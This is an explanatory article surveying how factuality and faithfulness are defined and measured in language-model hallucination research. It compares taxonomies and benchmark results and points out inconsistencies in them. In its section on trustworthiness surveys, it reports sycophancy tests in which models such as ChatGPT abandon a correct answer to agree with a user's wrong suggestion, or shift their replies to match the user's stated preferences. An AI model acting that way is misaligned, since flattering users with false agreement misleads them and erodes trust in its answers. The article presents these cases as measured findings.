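# Factuality and faithfulness in language-model evaluation: the main surveys, their taxonomies and their measures

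## What factuality and faithfulness mean

Factuality and faithfulness are two standards for judging a language model's output. Factuality is agreement with established facts about the world. Faithfulness is agreement with the model's input, such as an article it had to summarise, a table it had to put into words or an instruction it had to follow. The facts or input that an evaluator checks the output against are called the reference.

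Models fail by both standards in fluent prose, which makes the failures hard to spot. Researchers call them hallucinations. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace the word to psychology, where it means a perception that feels real although nothing outside the person causes it. Hallucinated text is similar in that it reads as if it rested on something. (Computer vision researchers had the word earlier and meant it kindly: for them a program "hallucinated" when it filled in plausible detail in a blurred image.)

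"Hallucination" first meant output that the input did not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how, as models became more capable, authors extended the word to output that is wrong about the world, whether or not the model had a source to work from. The word now covers both failures, so a "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows which reference the evaluator checked the output against.

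### The bridge example

Suppose a model has to report the contents of a note that reads "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1931". The note is wrong, because the bridge opened on 19 March 1932.

| The model writes | Faithful to the note? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | yes | no |
| The bridge opened in 1932. | no | yes |
| The bridge opened in the 1930s. | yes | yes |
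| The bridge opened in 1923. | no | no |

(1923 is the year construction began, so the last answer is an easy slip to make.)

The "1930s" answer passes the faithfulness test because the source entails it. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If the bridge opened in 1931, it opened in the 1930s. A faithful output can therefore use words that the source lacks and say less than the source does, as long as the source entails it. Each row of the table is a claim, meaning a single checkable statement. A real answer may contain dozens of claims, some of which pass and some of which fail, so evaluators often split it into claims before checking.

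A reader can check the second column without knowing anything about Sydney. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy for training hallucination detectors, makes this part of its definition of faithfulness errors, which an evaluator identifies without relying on external facts. Someone with a good encyclopedia could fill in the third column without seeing the note.

The most useful test cases are those where the factual answer and the faithful answer differ. When a source is accurate, a model that ignores it and answers from memory will often write the same thing as a model that read it. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) avoids this problem by using passages that imply something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A model that then answers "Rome" has used the passage, and one that answers "Paris" has not, even though Paris is correct.

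A benchmark's name does not reliably show whether it measures factuality or faithfulness. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) ranks models on requests about long documents and reports a "factuality score". In the terms above, that score measures faithfulness, because the model must rely only on the document, even where outside knowledge conflicts with it. Under that rule, "1931" would earn the point and "1932" would lose it. LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's output, assign the scores. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version that keeps the same prompts and replaces the judges.

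### Where the distinction began

The distinction in this form goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). Abstractive summarisation means writing a summary in new words instead of copying sentences from the source. The team, at Google Research, wanted to know how often the summarisation systems of the time made things up.

"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" (2020) examined 500 BBC news articles drawn at random from the test portion of XSum, a collection of 226,711 articles that each come with a one-sentence summary. Each article was paired with five summaries, one from each of four neural systems and one written by a BBC journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs and marked every part of the summary that the article did not support, except for paraphrases and anything a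 reader could infer. They labelled each marked passage an intrinsic hallucination if it misused material from the article, or an extrinsic hallucination if it added material that the article does not contain.

In a second round, the annotators judged whether each of the 1,869 machine summaries with at least one marked hallucination was true, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. The figures below are percentages of all 500 summaries from each writer. A summary can contain both kinds of hallucination, so it can count in both columns.

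| Writer of the summary | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic, yet true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (recurrent network that can copy words) | 75.3 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 2.2 |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 78.5 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 5.0 |
| TranS2S (Transformer, no pretraining) | 79.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 3.4 |
| BertS2S (Transformer, pretrained on general text) | 73.1 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 6.6 |
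| BBC journalists | 76.9 | 7.4 | 73.1 | not judged |

More than 70% of the summaries from every system contained a hallucination, and most of the hallucinations were extrinsic. Very few of the extrinsic hallucinations were true. The last column is a percentage of all of a system's summaries, although BertS2S's 6.6% is described at one point in the paper's text as a percentage of its hallucinations. Dividing the last column by the extrinsic column shows that, among summaries with extrinsic hallucinations, about one in ten was true for BertS2S and about one in thirty for PtGen. Across the four systems, about 94% of such summaries failed the truth test, which is consistent with the paper's headline figure of "over 90%".

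That test was hard to pass because all three annotators had to call the summary factual. They judged it as a whole, so one invented name made it fail, however many correct additions it had. The paper gives an example from a fifth system, which the team dropped before the human study. Its summary of an article about the London mayoral race adds the year, 2016, which is correct but appears nowhere in the article, and a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. The 94% is a fair figure for summaries but probably overstates how often individual additions are wrong.

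The hallucination rate in the journalists' row is about as high as the systems' because XSum uses the sentence that introduces each article as its summary, and journalists often put facts there that the body never repeats. Maynez and colleagues assumed that these additions were true and did not check them. Systems trained on such pairs learn to add information too, but without the journalist's knowledge of what happened, so the dataset accounts for part of the 70%. The systems are long out of date, and their rates are now only of historical interest. The lasting finding is that evaluators can judge whether the article supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true, and that the two judgments give different rates.

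The same study tested automatic measures. The team trained a classifier to estimate whether one text entails another and ran it on the articles and summaries. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the human judgments of faithfulness and 0.26 with those of factuality. For ROUGE-1, a standard count of the words that a summary shares with a human-written one, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.13. The entailment scores probably matched faithfulness better than factuality because the classifier compares the summary only with the article. As the paper points out, a system can get a perfect entailment score by copying the article's first sentence.

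Maynez and colleagues would accept hallucinations that improve a summary, provided the result is factual given the document and background knowledge. They also reported that the field had no consensus on whether adding true information that is not in the document is a fault.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Ji and colleagues adopted the two kinds of hallucination and defined them more precisely. In their definitions, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination is output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, the source says that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that puts the approval in 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that says China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the source doesn't mention this.

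In symbols, let S be the source and C a claim, and write S ⊨ C for "S entails C". Then:

- C is faithful if S ⊨ C.
- C is an intrinsic hallucination if S ⊨ ¬C, that is, if the source entails that C is false.
- C is an extrinsic hallucination if neither holds.

These three lines don't mention whether C is true. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) recasts the scheme in logical form and also observes that the only question is whether output matches input.

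Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations are both unfaithful to the source, and either can be true or false, so intrinsic/extrinsic cannot be another name for factuality/faithfulness. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) comes close to equating the two distinctions, with intrinsic errors as the unfaithful ones and extrinsic errors as the false ones. Suppose the source is a note that gives 1931 as the opening year of a bridge that opened in 1932. "It opened in 1932" is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the note. The note doesn't mention traffic lanes, so "it has eight traffic lanes", which is true, and "it has ten traffic lanes", which is false, are both extrinsic. "It opened in 1931" is false, but it is neither kind of hallucination because the note supports it.

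The two papers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations differently. One of the London summaries calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions Khan and the office, but not whether he had held it. Maynez and colleagues count this error as intrinsic because the system built it from material in the article. Under the definition in Ji and colleagues it looks extrinsic, because the article does not contradict it. Maynez and colleagues also give the example of a journalist who writes "President Obama" above an article that names Barack Obama and the presidency without connecting them. They call this an intrinsic hallucination that a careful human might produce, but it too looks extrinsic under the other definition. Comparing intrinsic rates across papers therefore requires knowing which definition the annotators used.

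Output can be true and still count as an extrinsic hallucination. Ji and colleagues count it as hallucination when a model reproduces somebody's real phone number from its training data, since the number is not in the input. They also find that researchers treat extrinsic content with caution, even though some of it is helpful, because nobody can verify it from the source. Researchers tolerate very little of it in summarisation but more in open-ended conversation, where a system that only repeated what it had been told would be dull.

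The extrinsic category also groups together rather different errors. Van Deemter imagines a source that describes a cheap Italian restaurant. The output "an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" adds a detail, while "a vegetarian restaurant" adds the same detail and omits that the restaurant is cheap and Italian. Both count as extrinsic, and the scheme has no term for the second output's omissions.

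### When there is no source text

These definitions assume a source document, S. Someone who asks a chat model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened has usually supplied only a question. An empty source entails only tautologies and contradicts only self-contradictions, so nearly every claim in the reply, right or wrong, counts as extrinsic, and the category is no use for sorting errors.

One way out is to let something else play the part of the source, and researchers have tried several candidates.

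Faithfulness is agreement with a source, and Ji and colleagues noted in 2022 that work on question answering already treated world knowledge as the source. Under that definition, any false answer contradicts the source, so faithfulness means the same as factuality.

Faithfulness can also be measured against the prompt. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark with human annotators, scores both factuality and faithfulness without a source document. It marks an answer as unfaithful when the model has misinterpreted the question. This is a much weaker requirement than the one for the BBC summaries, because an answer that gets the year wrong is still faithful if the model interpreted the question correctly.

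*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) defines a hallucination as a claim that the model's training data does not support, and some authors have redefined "extrinsic" along the same lines. Van Deemter had already pointed out a problem with treating training data as the input. A large body of text contradicts itself somewhere, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so every possible output would strictly count as faithful. He mentions logics that tolerate contradictions as a way around this, though they would considerably complicate the idea of output "following from" input.

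He himself thinks that for open-ended uses, evaluators mostly have to judge whether the output is true. They can do this for the opening date of a bridge, but he doubts that anyone can always do it objectively for a political essay.

In a section on large language models, updated in January 2024, Ji and colleagues widened their definition of the "fact" that output must agree with to include both the input and world knowledge. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* that categories made for single tasks no longer fitted general-purpose systems whose hallucinations are mostly factual errors. They proposed a new taxonomy with factuality and faithfulness as its two main categories. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the same two categories.

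## The two-axis taxonomy of Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues posted their survey in 2023, revised it in 2024 and published it in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* in 2025. Its taxonomy has two branches, factuality and faithfulness. Faithfulness requires the model's answer to agree with both the input and itself. Self-contradiction fits oddly under faithfulness because the user has no part in it, and some later authors have not kept it there.

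The two branches contain seven kinds of error in all. The examples are the survey's own, shortened.

| Branch | Kind of error | Request | Reply | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality: contradiction | Entity error | Edison's main contributions | Edison developed the first practical telephone | That was Alexander Graham Bell |
| Factuality: contradiction | Relation error | Edison's main contributions | Edison invented the light bulb | He improved existing designs |
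| Factuality: fabrication | Unverifiable claim | Environmental impact of building the Eiffel Tower | It drove the Parisian tiger to extinction | There is no evidence of such an animal |
| Factuality: fabrication | Overclaim | Environmental impact of building the Eiffel Tower | It is widely recognised as the start of the global green architecture movement | The movement has many roots |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | Translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish | The capital of France is Paris | The model answered the question and did not translate it |
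| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | Summarise a passage that says the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa | The Nile rises in the mountain ranges of central Africa | The passage says otherwise |
| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | Solve 2x + 3 = 11 step by step | 2x = 8, so x = 3 | The last step does not follow |

(The survey's running text gives the wrong solution as x = 4, which is the correct one. Its table of examples has x = 3, the mistake the authors evidently meant.)

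Let W be established knowledge and C a claim. C is a contradiction if it conflicts with W (W ⊨ ¬C), and a fabrication if W neither supports it nor rules it out (W entails neither C nor ¬C). These are the conditions for intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, with established knowledge in place of the source text. Huang and colleagues don't put it this way, but they describe their taxonomy as building on the work of Ji and colleagues. In their section on definitions, they redefine extrinsic hallucination as output that can't be verified against either the source *or external knowledge bases*, which is very close to what they then call fabrication.

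The taxonomy doesn't make the same distinction for faithfulness. The Nile summary contradicts its passage, so it is intrinsic under the older scheme. Huang and colleagues class it as context inconsistency, but they also put a model's assumption that a nurse is a woman in that category when the text doesn't mention gender, and that is an addition, not a contradiction. Anyone who wants to know whether a summariser contradicts its sources or adds to them still needs the older categories.

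The finest divisions are also hard to apply. Edison improved the telephone as well as the light bulb, devising a better telephone transmitter in the 1870s, so an annotator could correct the telephone sentence by changing the name to Bell or by changing "developed" to "improved". The first correction makes it an entity error and the second a relation error. The tiger example is also ambiguous, because a zoologist would probably say that no tiger has ever been native to the Paris region, which makes the claim false rather than unverifiable. These ambiguities would matter a good deal to someone who published a separate rate for each of the seven kinds, though not to someone who only needs to know the branch.

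### The case for two axes

The scheme suits chat models, which people often use without providing a source text. Huang and colleagues classify a false answer to a bare question as a factuality error, a reply that does the wrong task as an instruction error, and a summary that misreports an attached article as a context error. The scheme covers all three kinds of request, which may come up in a single chat.

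The taxonomy also separates errors that need different repairs. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat, when the shop's policy allows 30. If the policy was not in the prompt, the model lacked the fact, and the shop can have its software retrieve the policy and add it. If the policy was already there, the model departed from it, so retrieving it again won't help. Huang and colleagues recommend retrieval for gaps in knowledge, but warn that irrelevant documents can make answers worse. They trace some faithfulness errors to a model's tendency, as its reply grows longer, to give more weight to the words it has just produced and less to the material it received.

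Reducing one kind of error may even increase the other. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, another survey of hallucination, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the later stages of training, which teach a model to do as users ask, often leave it overconfident. They write that this training should reduce faithfulness errors but may increase factual ones. If they are right, a single hallucination rate could stay flat while factual errors replaced faithfulness errors.

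Another argument is that each branch has its own set of detection methods. For factuality, Huang and colleagues list fact-checking (against outside sources or the model's own knowledge) and estimates of the model's uncertainty. For faithfulness, they list five families: measures of overlap with the source, trained classifiers, question answering, uncertainty estimates, and LLM judges.

This is only partly true. A checker does need an encyclopedia for the Edison sentences and the passage for the Nile sentence. But uncertainty estimates appear under both branches, and none of the five families is specific to instruction errors or logical errors. An evaluator could ask an LLM judge whether a reply did the right task, but the judges described in the survey compare an output with a source. So the faithfulness branch leads to methods for only one of its three kinds of error. The survey's long chapter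 on remedies mostly groups them by the cause of the error, which can be flawed data, flawed training, or flaws in how the model picks its words.

### Where the benchmarks fall

Huang and colleagues apply the two axes to seventeen existing benchmarks in a table. The table has columns for factuality and faithfulness and also gives each benchmark's task. Some benchmarks ask a model questions to see how often it makes mistakes. Others test detectors, which are programs that look for hallucinations in model-written text. The benchmarks divide as follows.

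| Task | Factuality only | Faithfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (tests a model) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection (tests a detector) | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Every benchmark that tests a model is marked for factuality only, and every benchmark that tests a detector is marked for faithfulness. A reader could therefore fill in the faithfulness column knowing only whether each benchmark tests a model or a detector.

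The faithfulness label fits detection benchmarks that come with source texts, as BAMBOO, ScreenEval and LSum plainly do. They pair a document with a summary, and the detector has to find what the document doesn't support. Other benchmarks under the label have no source text. For SelfCheckGPT-WikiBio, GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style biographies of real people, and annotators then marked the sentences. Huang and colleagues write that this annotation was "for factuality", yet they tick faithfulness and not factuality in their table. They also put NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, under faithfulness, because a detection benchmark called SAC³ draws on it. TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, is there too. DROP, which is in the same benchmark as TriviaQA, fits the label much better because its questions are about supplied passages.

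The survey is also inconsistent about SelfCheckGPT, a method that samples several answers to one prompt and looks for disagreement among them. The chapter on detection classifies the method under factuality, but the table classifies the data for testing it under faithfulness.

The faithfulness column seems to record whether a benchmark tests detectors. The caption can be read as giving a benchmark the factuality tick if researchers use it to evaluate a model's factuality, and the faithfulness tick if they use it "to detect faithfulness hallucination". The survey also counts self-consistency as part of faithfulness, and several of these detectors look for inconsistency, but this explains the ticks less well. The annotators of the biographies recorded whether sentences were accurate, not whether they agreed with one another. The survey also defines logical inconsistency as a conflict *within*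 an answer, while SelfCheckGPT compares separate answers.

The mislabelled column doesn't undermine the definitions of the categories, but it can mislead anyone who uses the table to choose a benchmark. A developer who wants to test a summariser's faithfulness might choose NQ-Open, which wouldn't show whether the summaries match their documents. The same trivia question can also fall on either axis, since it tests factuality when a model answers it and faithfulness when a detector grades the answer.

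### Self-contradiction

Huang and colleagues place logical inconsistency under faithfulness because they see the internal consistency of a model's output as another sign of its faithfulness. A better argument is that a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier output. By the time the model produces "x = 3", the line "2x = 8" is part of its input, and departing from that line looks a lot like departing from a passage about the Nile. A reader can also spot both errors without outside facts.

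An output can be fully faithful to its source and still contradict itself. Suppose an article gives 1931 as a bridge's opening year in one paragraph and 1932 in another. A summary that states both years as fact is faithful to the article but inconsistent. Calling it unfaithful would favour a summary that picked one year and hid the conflict.

The equation is a poor illustration in any case, because x = 3 would contradict the user's own equation, which entails x = 4, even if the model had shown no working. A clearer example would be a reply to a bare question that gives a bridge eight traffic lanes in one sentence and six in another. A reader who knows nothing about the bridge can tell that at least one of those sentences is false, but not which, so self-contradiction is useful mainly as a warning of factual error. Huang and colleagues treat it in much this way in discussing detection. Their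 factuality methods include one in which a second model cross-examines the first and looks for conflicting claims.

Li and colleagues take logical inconsistency out of faithfulness and make it a third category. This seems better, because an evaluator can detect it by checking the output against itself, without consulting the world or the input. They also describe an earlier three-way scheme, which they credit to Banerjee and colleagues, that gives self-contradiction its own category, "context-conflicting" hallucination. "Context" there means the model's own previous output, whereas Huang and colleagues use the word for the supplied text.

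Huang and colleagues describe logical inconsistency as including skipped steps and drift from the topic, but their formal definition requires two propositions that contradict each other. It therefore doesn't cover a bad inference such as "The bridge is made of steel, so it opened in 1932", in which both halves are true and neither contradicts the other.

### How later authors divide faithfulness

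Later work has changed the factuality branch little but divides the faithfulness branch in different ways. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a benchmark of detection methods, also has three categories, but its third is instead instruction hallucination, in which a model breaks an explicit requirement of the prompt, such as a length limit or a format. The table below shows where four works would put the same errors.

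| Error | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cherif | *HalluScore* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a supplied text | faithfulness | faithfulness, if the request implies agreement with the text | faithfulness | no supplied texts |
| Does the wrong task | faithfulness | faithfulness | instruction | faithfulness, if the model misread the question |
| Contradicts itself | faithfulness | logical inconsistency | no category | no category |
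| Answers only part of the question | no category of its own | faithfulness | instruction | no category |

Li and colleagues count an answer as a faithfulness hallucination when it fails to satisfy at least one explicit or implicit instruction in the query. A summary that misreports its article falls under this definition only because "summarise this article" implicitly requires the summary to agree with the article. Cherif reserves faithfulness for agreement with the supplied text and puts instruction-following in a separate category. Two studies could therefore each use a recent definition to report a "faithfulness rate" and count entirely different errors, if one counted only broken formatting rules and the other only misreported passages.

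Li and colleagues add a type called procedural hallucination, which they describe as reaching a correct statement through flawed reasoning or without proper evidence, so that the model is right only by luck. The idea is reasonable, since a model that guesses correctly once may not do so again, but their formula doesn't capture it. The formula requires that every statement in the answer is true and that no single item in the training data supports any of them, and it doesn't mention reasoning. It would therefore classify a correct summary of this morning's news as a hallucination, even if the user asked for one, because the training data is older than the news. It would do the same to a correct answer that two training documents establish together but neither establishes alone. The formula also adds the training data as a reference for checking the answer, alongside the world, the query and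 the answer itself.

Huang and colleagues concede that their three categories overlap. Their example is a reply to a request to describe Joe Biden's achievements as US president. The reply says he took office in 2020 (it was January 2021) and credits him with tariffs introduced under Donald Trump. They judge it to be false, self-contradictory and off the subject. Any scheme that sorts errors by what they conflict with will have cases like this, because one sentence can conflict with several things. The rates for the categories therefore shouldn't be added up in an evaluation as though each bad answer appeared only once.

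Cherif sets out three types of hallucination but does not measure them separately. The test uses 150 questions from three existing sets: TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions; Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open; and ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) answered all the questions, and software marked the 600 answers right or wrong by comparing them with the answers supplied in each set. The software marked an answer wrong whether it ignored the instruction or got the fact wrong.

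*HalluScan* still gives some evidence on whether the branches predict which detector will work. Cherif expects entailment classifiers to do best on faithfulness errors, and nearly all the errors here are presumably factual. Consistent with this, the classifier did poorly, scoring 0.584 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while simply asking the model how confident it was scored 0.688. But the method built specially for factual errors, which looks up evidence for each claim, came last at 0.454. Cherif had reversed this method's scores as a correction. Without the reversal the figure would be 0.546, so the method was near guessing either way. The result may not carry over from such small models to larger ones, but it doesn't support the idea that knowing the branch is enough to choose a detector.

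The Arabic question-answering benchmark *HalluScore* reports the two axes separately. It is unrelated to a metric of the same name in *HalluScan*. Its introduction describes faithfulness hallucination as content that the input doesn't support, but its annotators counted only misread questions as faithfulness hallucinations. They graded 17 models on 827 questions. The table shows some of the results as percentages of all answers.

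| Model | Faithfulness errors | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 25.15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.85 | 33.01 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.73 | 59.49 |
| Grok 4 | 0.97 | 65.42 |
| Fanar (Arabic model) | 10.04 | 79.32 |
| Noon (Arabic model) | 13.30 | 85.01 |

The newest models in the study date from 2025, and the questions are deliberately hard. The team discarded most of its original questions, keeping only those on which at least three of the 17 tested models had hallucinated, and then wrote 500 similar ones. The rates therefore don't show how often the models hallucinate in everyday use. Comparing the columns is more informative. GPT-5 and Qwen3 235B each misread six of the 827 questions, so a benchmark that measured only faithfulness would have ranked them equal, but Qwen3 gave more than twice as many false answers.

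Factual errors dominate for every model, which is what Huang and colleagues claimed about language models in general. But this benchmark was almost bound to show this, because it has no documents to misreport and the only instruction in its prompt is to give a short answer in Arabic. Some of its questions also make the two labels hard to tell apart. One question is when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule, but the country was never under colonial rule. An answer that gives a date accepts this false premise, and could be called either a misreading of the question or a false statement about history. Under the annotation rules it is a factual hallucination, as is any made-up fact in reply to an unanswerable question. A different rule would move errors from the second column to the first without any change in the models.

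Faithfulness can get less attention in broader surveys. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, which covers literature up to May 2025, treats hallucination as one of nine topics, alongside topics such as privacy, security and fairness. Its introduction describes the problem as a model stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. That description fits the Edison sentences, but not the model that was supposed to translate a question into Spanish and instead replied that the capital of France is Paris, because that reply is true.

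### What the scheme leaves out

The taxonomy doesn't measure how serious an error is. A wrong year for a bridge and a wrong dose for a medicine are both factual contradictions. Li and colleagues object that broad taxonomies misdescribe errors in particular fields, such as medicine, where the usual problems are inaccurate clinical references and mistaken diagnoses. Their own three categories are just as broad and have the same problem. Li and colleagues do allow for degrees in one example, in which a user asks when Biden took office and whom he defeated. They call a reply that gives only the date a faithfulness hallucination to a lesser degree than a reply that addresses neither point. Their formula allows only yes or no, though counting the unmet instructions (one out of two, or two out of two) would be an easy way to add degrees.

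*HalluScore* has a rough version of severity as well. If the main answer is right but the model adds a false detail, the annotators record the reply as not hallucinated and note the detail separately as a "partial hallucination". Claude Opus 4, whose answers averaged about 25 words, had more partial hallucinations than GPT-5, whose answers averaged about 8. A longer answer can contain more errors, and a scheme that only sorts errors by kind doesn't count the correct material around them.

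The taxonomy can classify misattributed citations, but it has no separate category to remind evaluators to look for them. Suppose a model makes a true claim and attributes it to a real paper that doesn't contain it. The claim passes the factuality test, so an evaluator will find the error only by checking the attribution as a separate claim. The false attribution could count as a relation error, or, if the paper was in the prompt, it is a context inconsistency. An evaluator who checks only the substance of each sentence will miss these errors.

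The taxonomy also does not consider how likely an error is to mislead the reader. "It opened in 1931, without question" and "possibly 1931, but do check" contain the same wrong year, but the first is more likely to mislead. By contrast, the annotators for *HalluScore* class a wrong answer as an ordinary error, not a hallucination, if the model expressed doubt about it.

A defender of the scheme can fairly reply that a taxonomy doesn't need to do much of this. Huang and colleagues classify the relation between a text and whatever it should agree with. How much harm an error does depends on who reads it and why. The wrong opening year is trivial in a pub quiz but could matter in a report on metal fatigue. An evaluator can sort errors by kind first and then score them for severity or effect on readers, and separating the two steps probably makes both more reliable. The same reply applies to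 critics who want the scheme to cover the decisions that people base on an answer. It is less convincing against those who say that the scheme leaves out the training data, since agreement with the training data is also a relation between texts.

The reply doesn't work for missing information either. Suppose a leaflet says to swallow a tablet with food and never to take it during pregnancy, and a summary mentions only the food. Everything in the summary is true and entailed by the leaflet, so it passes on both axes. But the omission is a fault in how the output relates to the input, which is what a taxonomy of text is meant to classify. Li and colleagues and Cherif both cover responses that leave part of a question unanswered, and an evaluator could extend either scheme to the leaflet by reading "summarise this" as an instruction to include the warnings. Huang and colleagues' category of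 instruction inconsistency could be extended in the same way, but their definition doesn't mention omissions, and their only example is a model that did the wrong task.

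## Trustworthiness surveys that make truthfulness one dimension among many

Some surveys start from trust rather than hallucination. They list what people would need from a language model before they could reasonably rely on it, such as safety, fairness and privacy. False output is one item on the list, usually under "truthfulness" or "reliability". Most of these schemes cover both factuality and faithfulness, though rarely under those names, alongside other faults.

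### Five kinds of unreliability

*Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides trustworthiness into seven categories: reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, adherence to social norms, and robustness. These contain 29 sub-categories, five of them under reliability. The survey's examples come from OpenAI models in mid-2023.

- **Misinformation** is wrong information that a model gives because it lacks the facts. ChatGPT put Luxembourg's transfer to the Austrian Habsburgs in 1684, while Wikipedia gives 1713.
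- **Hallucination** is confident output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source. An older model named 2019 as the year in which an invented basketball player joined the NBA.
- **Inconsistency** is giving different answers to the same question. ChatGPT worked out 300 + 200 × 190 as 8,900, then as 38,300 (which is right) when the user asked for the steps.
- **Miscalibration** is confidence that doesn't match accuracy. ChatGPT was "certain" that Argentina had won the football World Cup twice, several months after its third win.
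- **Sycophancy** is telling users what they want to hear. ChatGPT calculated 10 × 10 + 5 as 105, but agreed to 150 when the user suggested it.

Only the hallucination category mentions a source, so faithfulness belongs there. Factual errors appear in all five categories, since every example contains a false reply. The categories differ mainly in the cause of the error, which is useful to someone who wants to prevent it, but they overlap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination can be seen as a form of misinformation. They also give an example in which ChatGPT names Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the NBA's record scorer, a few months after LeBron James had passed him. Like the answer about Argentina, this one used to be true, but they put it under robustness.

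Liu and colleagues' one example of an intrinsic hallucination, in which a model contradicts its source, is doubtful. According to the source, *House of Anubis* is based on a Dutch-Belgian television series and "it first aired in September 2006". When asked when the Dutch-Belgian series first aired, ChatGPT replied that the year was unspecified. But "it" could refer to either series, and *House of Anubis* is the slightly likelier reading grammatically, so ChatGPT's answer is defensible.

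The same question illustrates their hallucination experiment, in which six models each answered 300 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 did best, and models not trained to follow instructions tended to do worst. But the team also counted irrelevant replies as hallucinations, so a model that ignored the multiple-choice format could get a high hallucination rate without making anything up.

### The truthfulness tests in TrustLLM

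In *TrustLLM*, last updated in March 2024, Sun, Huang and colleagues name eight dimensions of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They tested 16 models on the first six and left out the last two, which they judged too difficult to benchmark. They define truthfulness as the accurate representation of information, facts and results.

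The table gives the highest and lowest results on each truthfulness test. The first two rows are averages over four datasets. The models are from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but they show how results can differ between tests grouped under one heading.

| Test | Data | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from "internal knowledge" | SQuAD2.0, CODAH, HotpotQA, AdversarialQA | GPT-4, 0.42 | Oasst-12b, 0.10 |
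| Checking claims against supplied evidence | Climate-FEVER, SciFact, COVID-Fact, HealthVer | GPT-4, 0.79 | PaLM 2, 0.53 |
| Hallucination: choosing the true answer | TruthfulQA | GPT-4, 0.835 | Vicuna-7b, 0.077 |
| Hallucination: judging answers | HaluEval | ChatGLM2, 0.600 | GPT-4, 0.320 |
| Hallucination: judging dialogue | HaluEval | ChatGLM2, 0.500 | GPT-4, 0.150 |
| Hallucination: judging summaries | HaluEval | GPT-4, 0.760 | Baichuan-13b, 0.170 |
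| Sycophancy towards a user's persona | Questions from users who describe themselves | Llama2-70b, 0.043 | ERNIE, 0.019 |
| Sycophancy towards a user's preference | 120 pairs of opposing opinions | ChatGPT, 25.7% changed | Llama2-7b, 58.7% changed |
| Correcting a false premise | 209 questions | GPT-4, 81.3% corrected | Oasst-12b, 22.1% corrected |

This comparison mixes factuality and faithfulness. AdversarialQA is in the "internal knowledge" row, but its prompt includes a paragraph and an instruction to answer from it, so it tests faithfulness. The second row also tests agreement with a supplied text. Sun and colleagues conclude from the higher scores in that row that access to evidence reduces misinformation. That may well be true, but the two rows use different tasks and scoring formulas, so comparing them can't show it. A fair test would use the same questions with and without the evidence.

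Some of the scores probably reflect how answers were marked more than what the models can do. CODAH asks a model to choose the most sensible ending to a sentence. The published example has four options, so guessing would score about 0.25, but none of the 16 models scored above 0.18, and GPT-4 scored 0.05. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that models struggle with common sense. It is more likely that the marking required an exact match with the supplied answer, and that models often chose correctly but worded their replies differently.

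The three HaluEval rows measure how well a model detects hallucinations, not how often it produces them. Each test gives the model a ready-made answer and asks whether it contains a hallucination. Sun and colleagues take high accuracy here to suggest that a model hallucinates less, but a model could be good at detecting hallucinations and still produce many. Random guessing would score 0.5 on a yes-or-no judgement, and no model beat that on dialogue. GPT-4's 0.150 is so far below chance that it suggests a problem with the prompt or the marking rather than poor judgement. If GPT-4 gave a clear verdict every time, reversing its verdicts would score 0.850.

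For the persona test, the team measured how closely a reply *r* resembles a non-sycophantic reference answer *n* and a sycophantic one *s*:

score(*r*) = cos(*r*, *n*) − cos(*r*, *s*)

Here cos is cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are when represented as lists of numbers. A higher score means less sycophancy. All 16 models scored between 0.019 and 0.043, so each model's replies were on average almost equally close to both references, and the ranking depends on very small differences.

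The preference test gives the model one prompt from a user who prefers practical gifts to symbolic ones and another from a user who prefers the reverse. ChatGPT judged whether the two replies meant the same thing, and it also ranked as the least sycophantic model. In the false-premise test, GPT-4 wrote most of the questions, judged the replies and ranked first. These results might be right, but they would be more convincing with a different judge.

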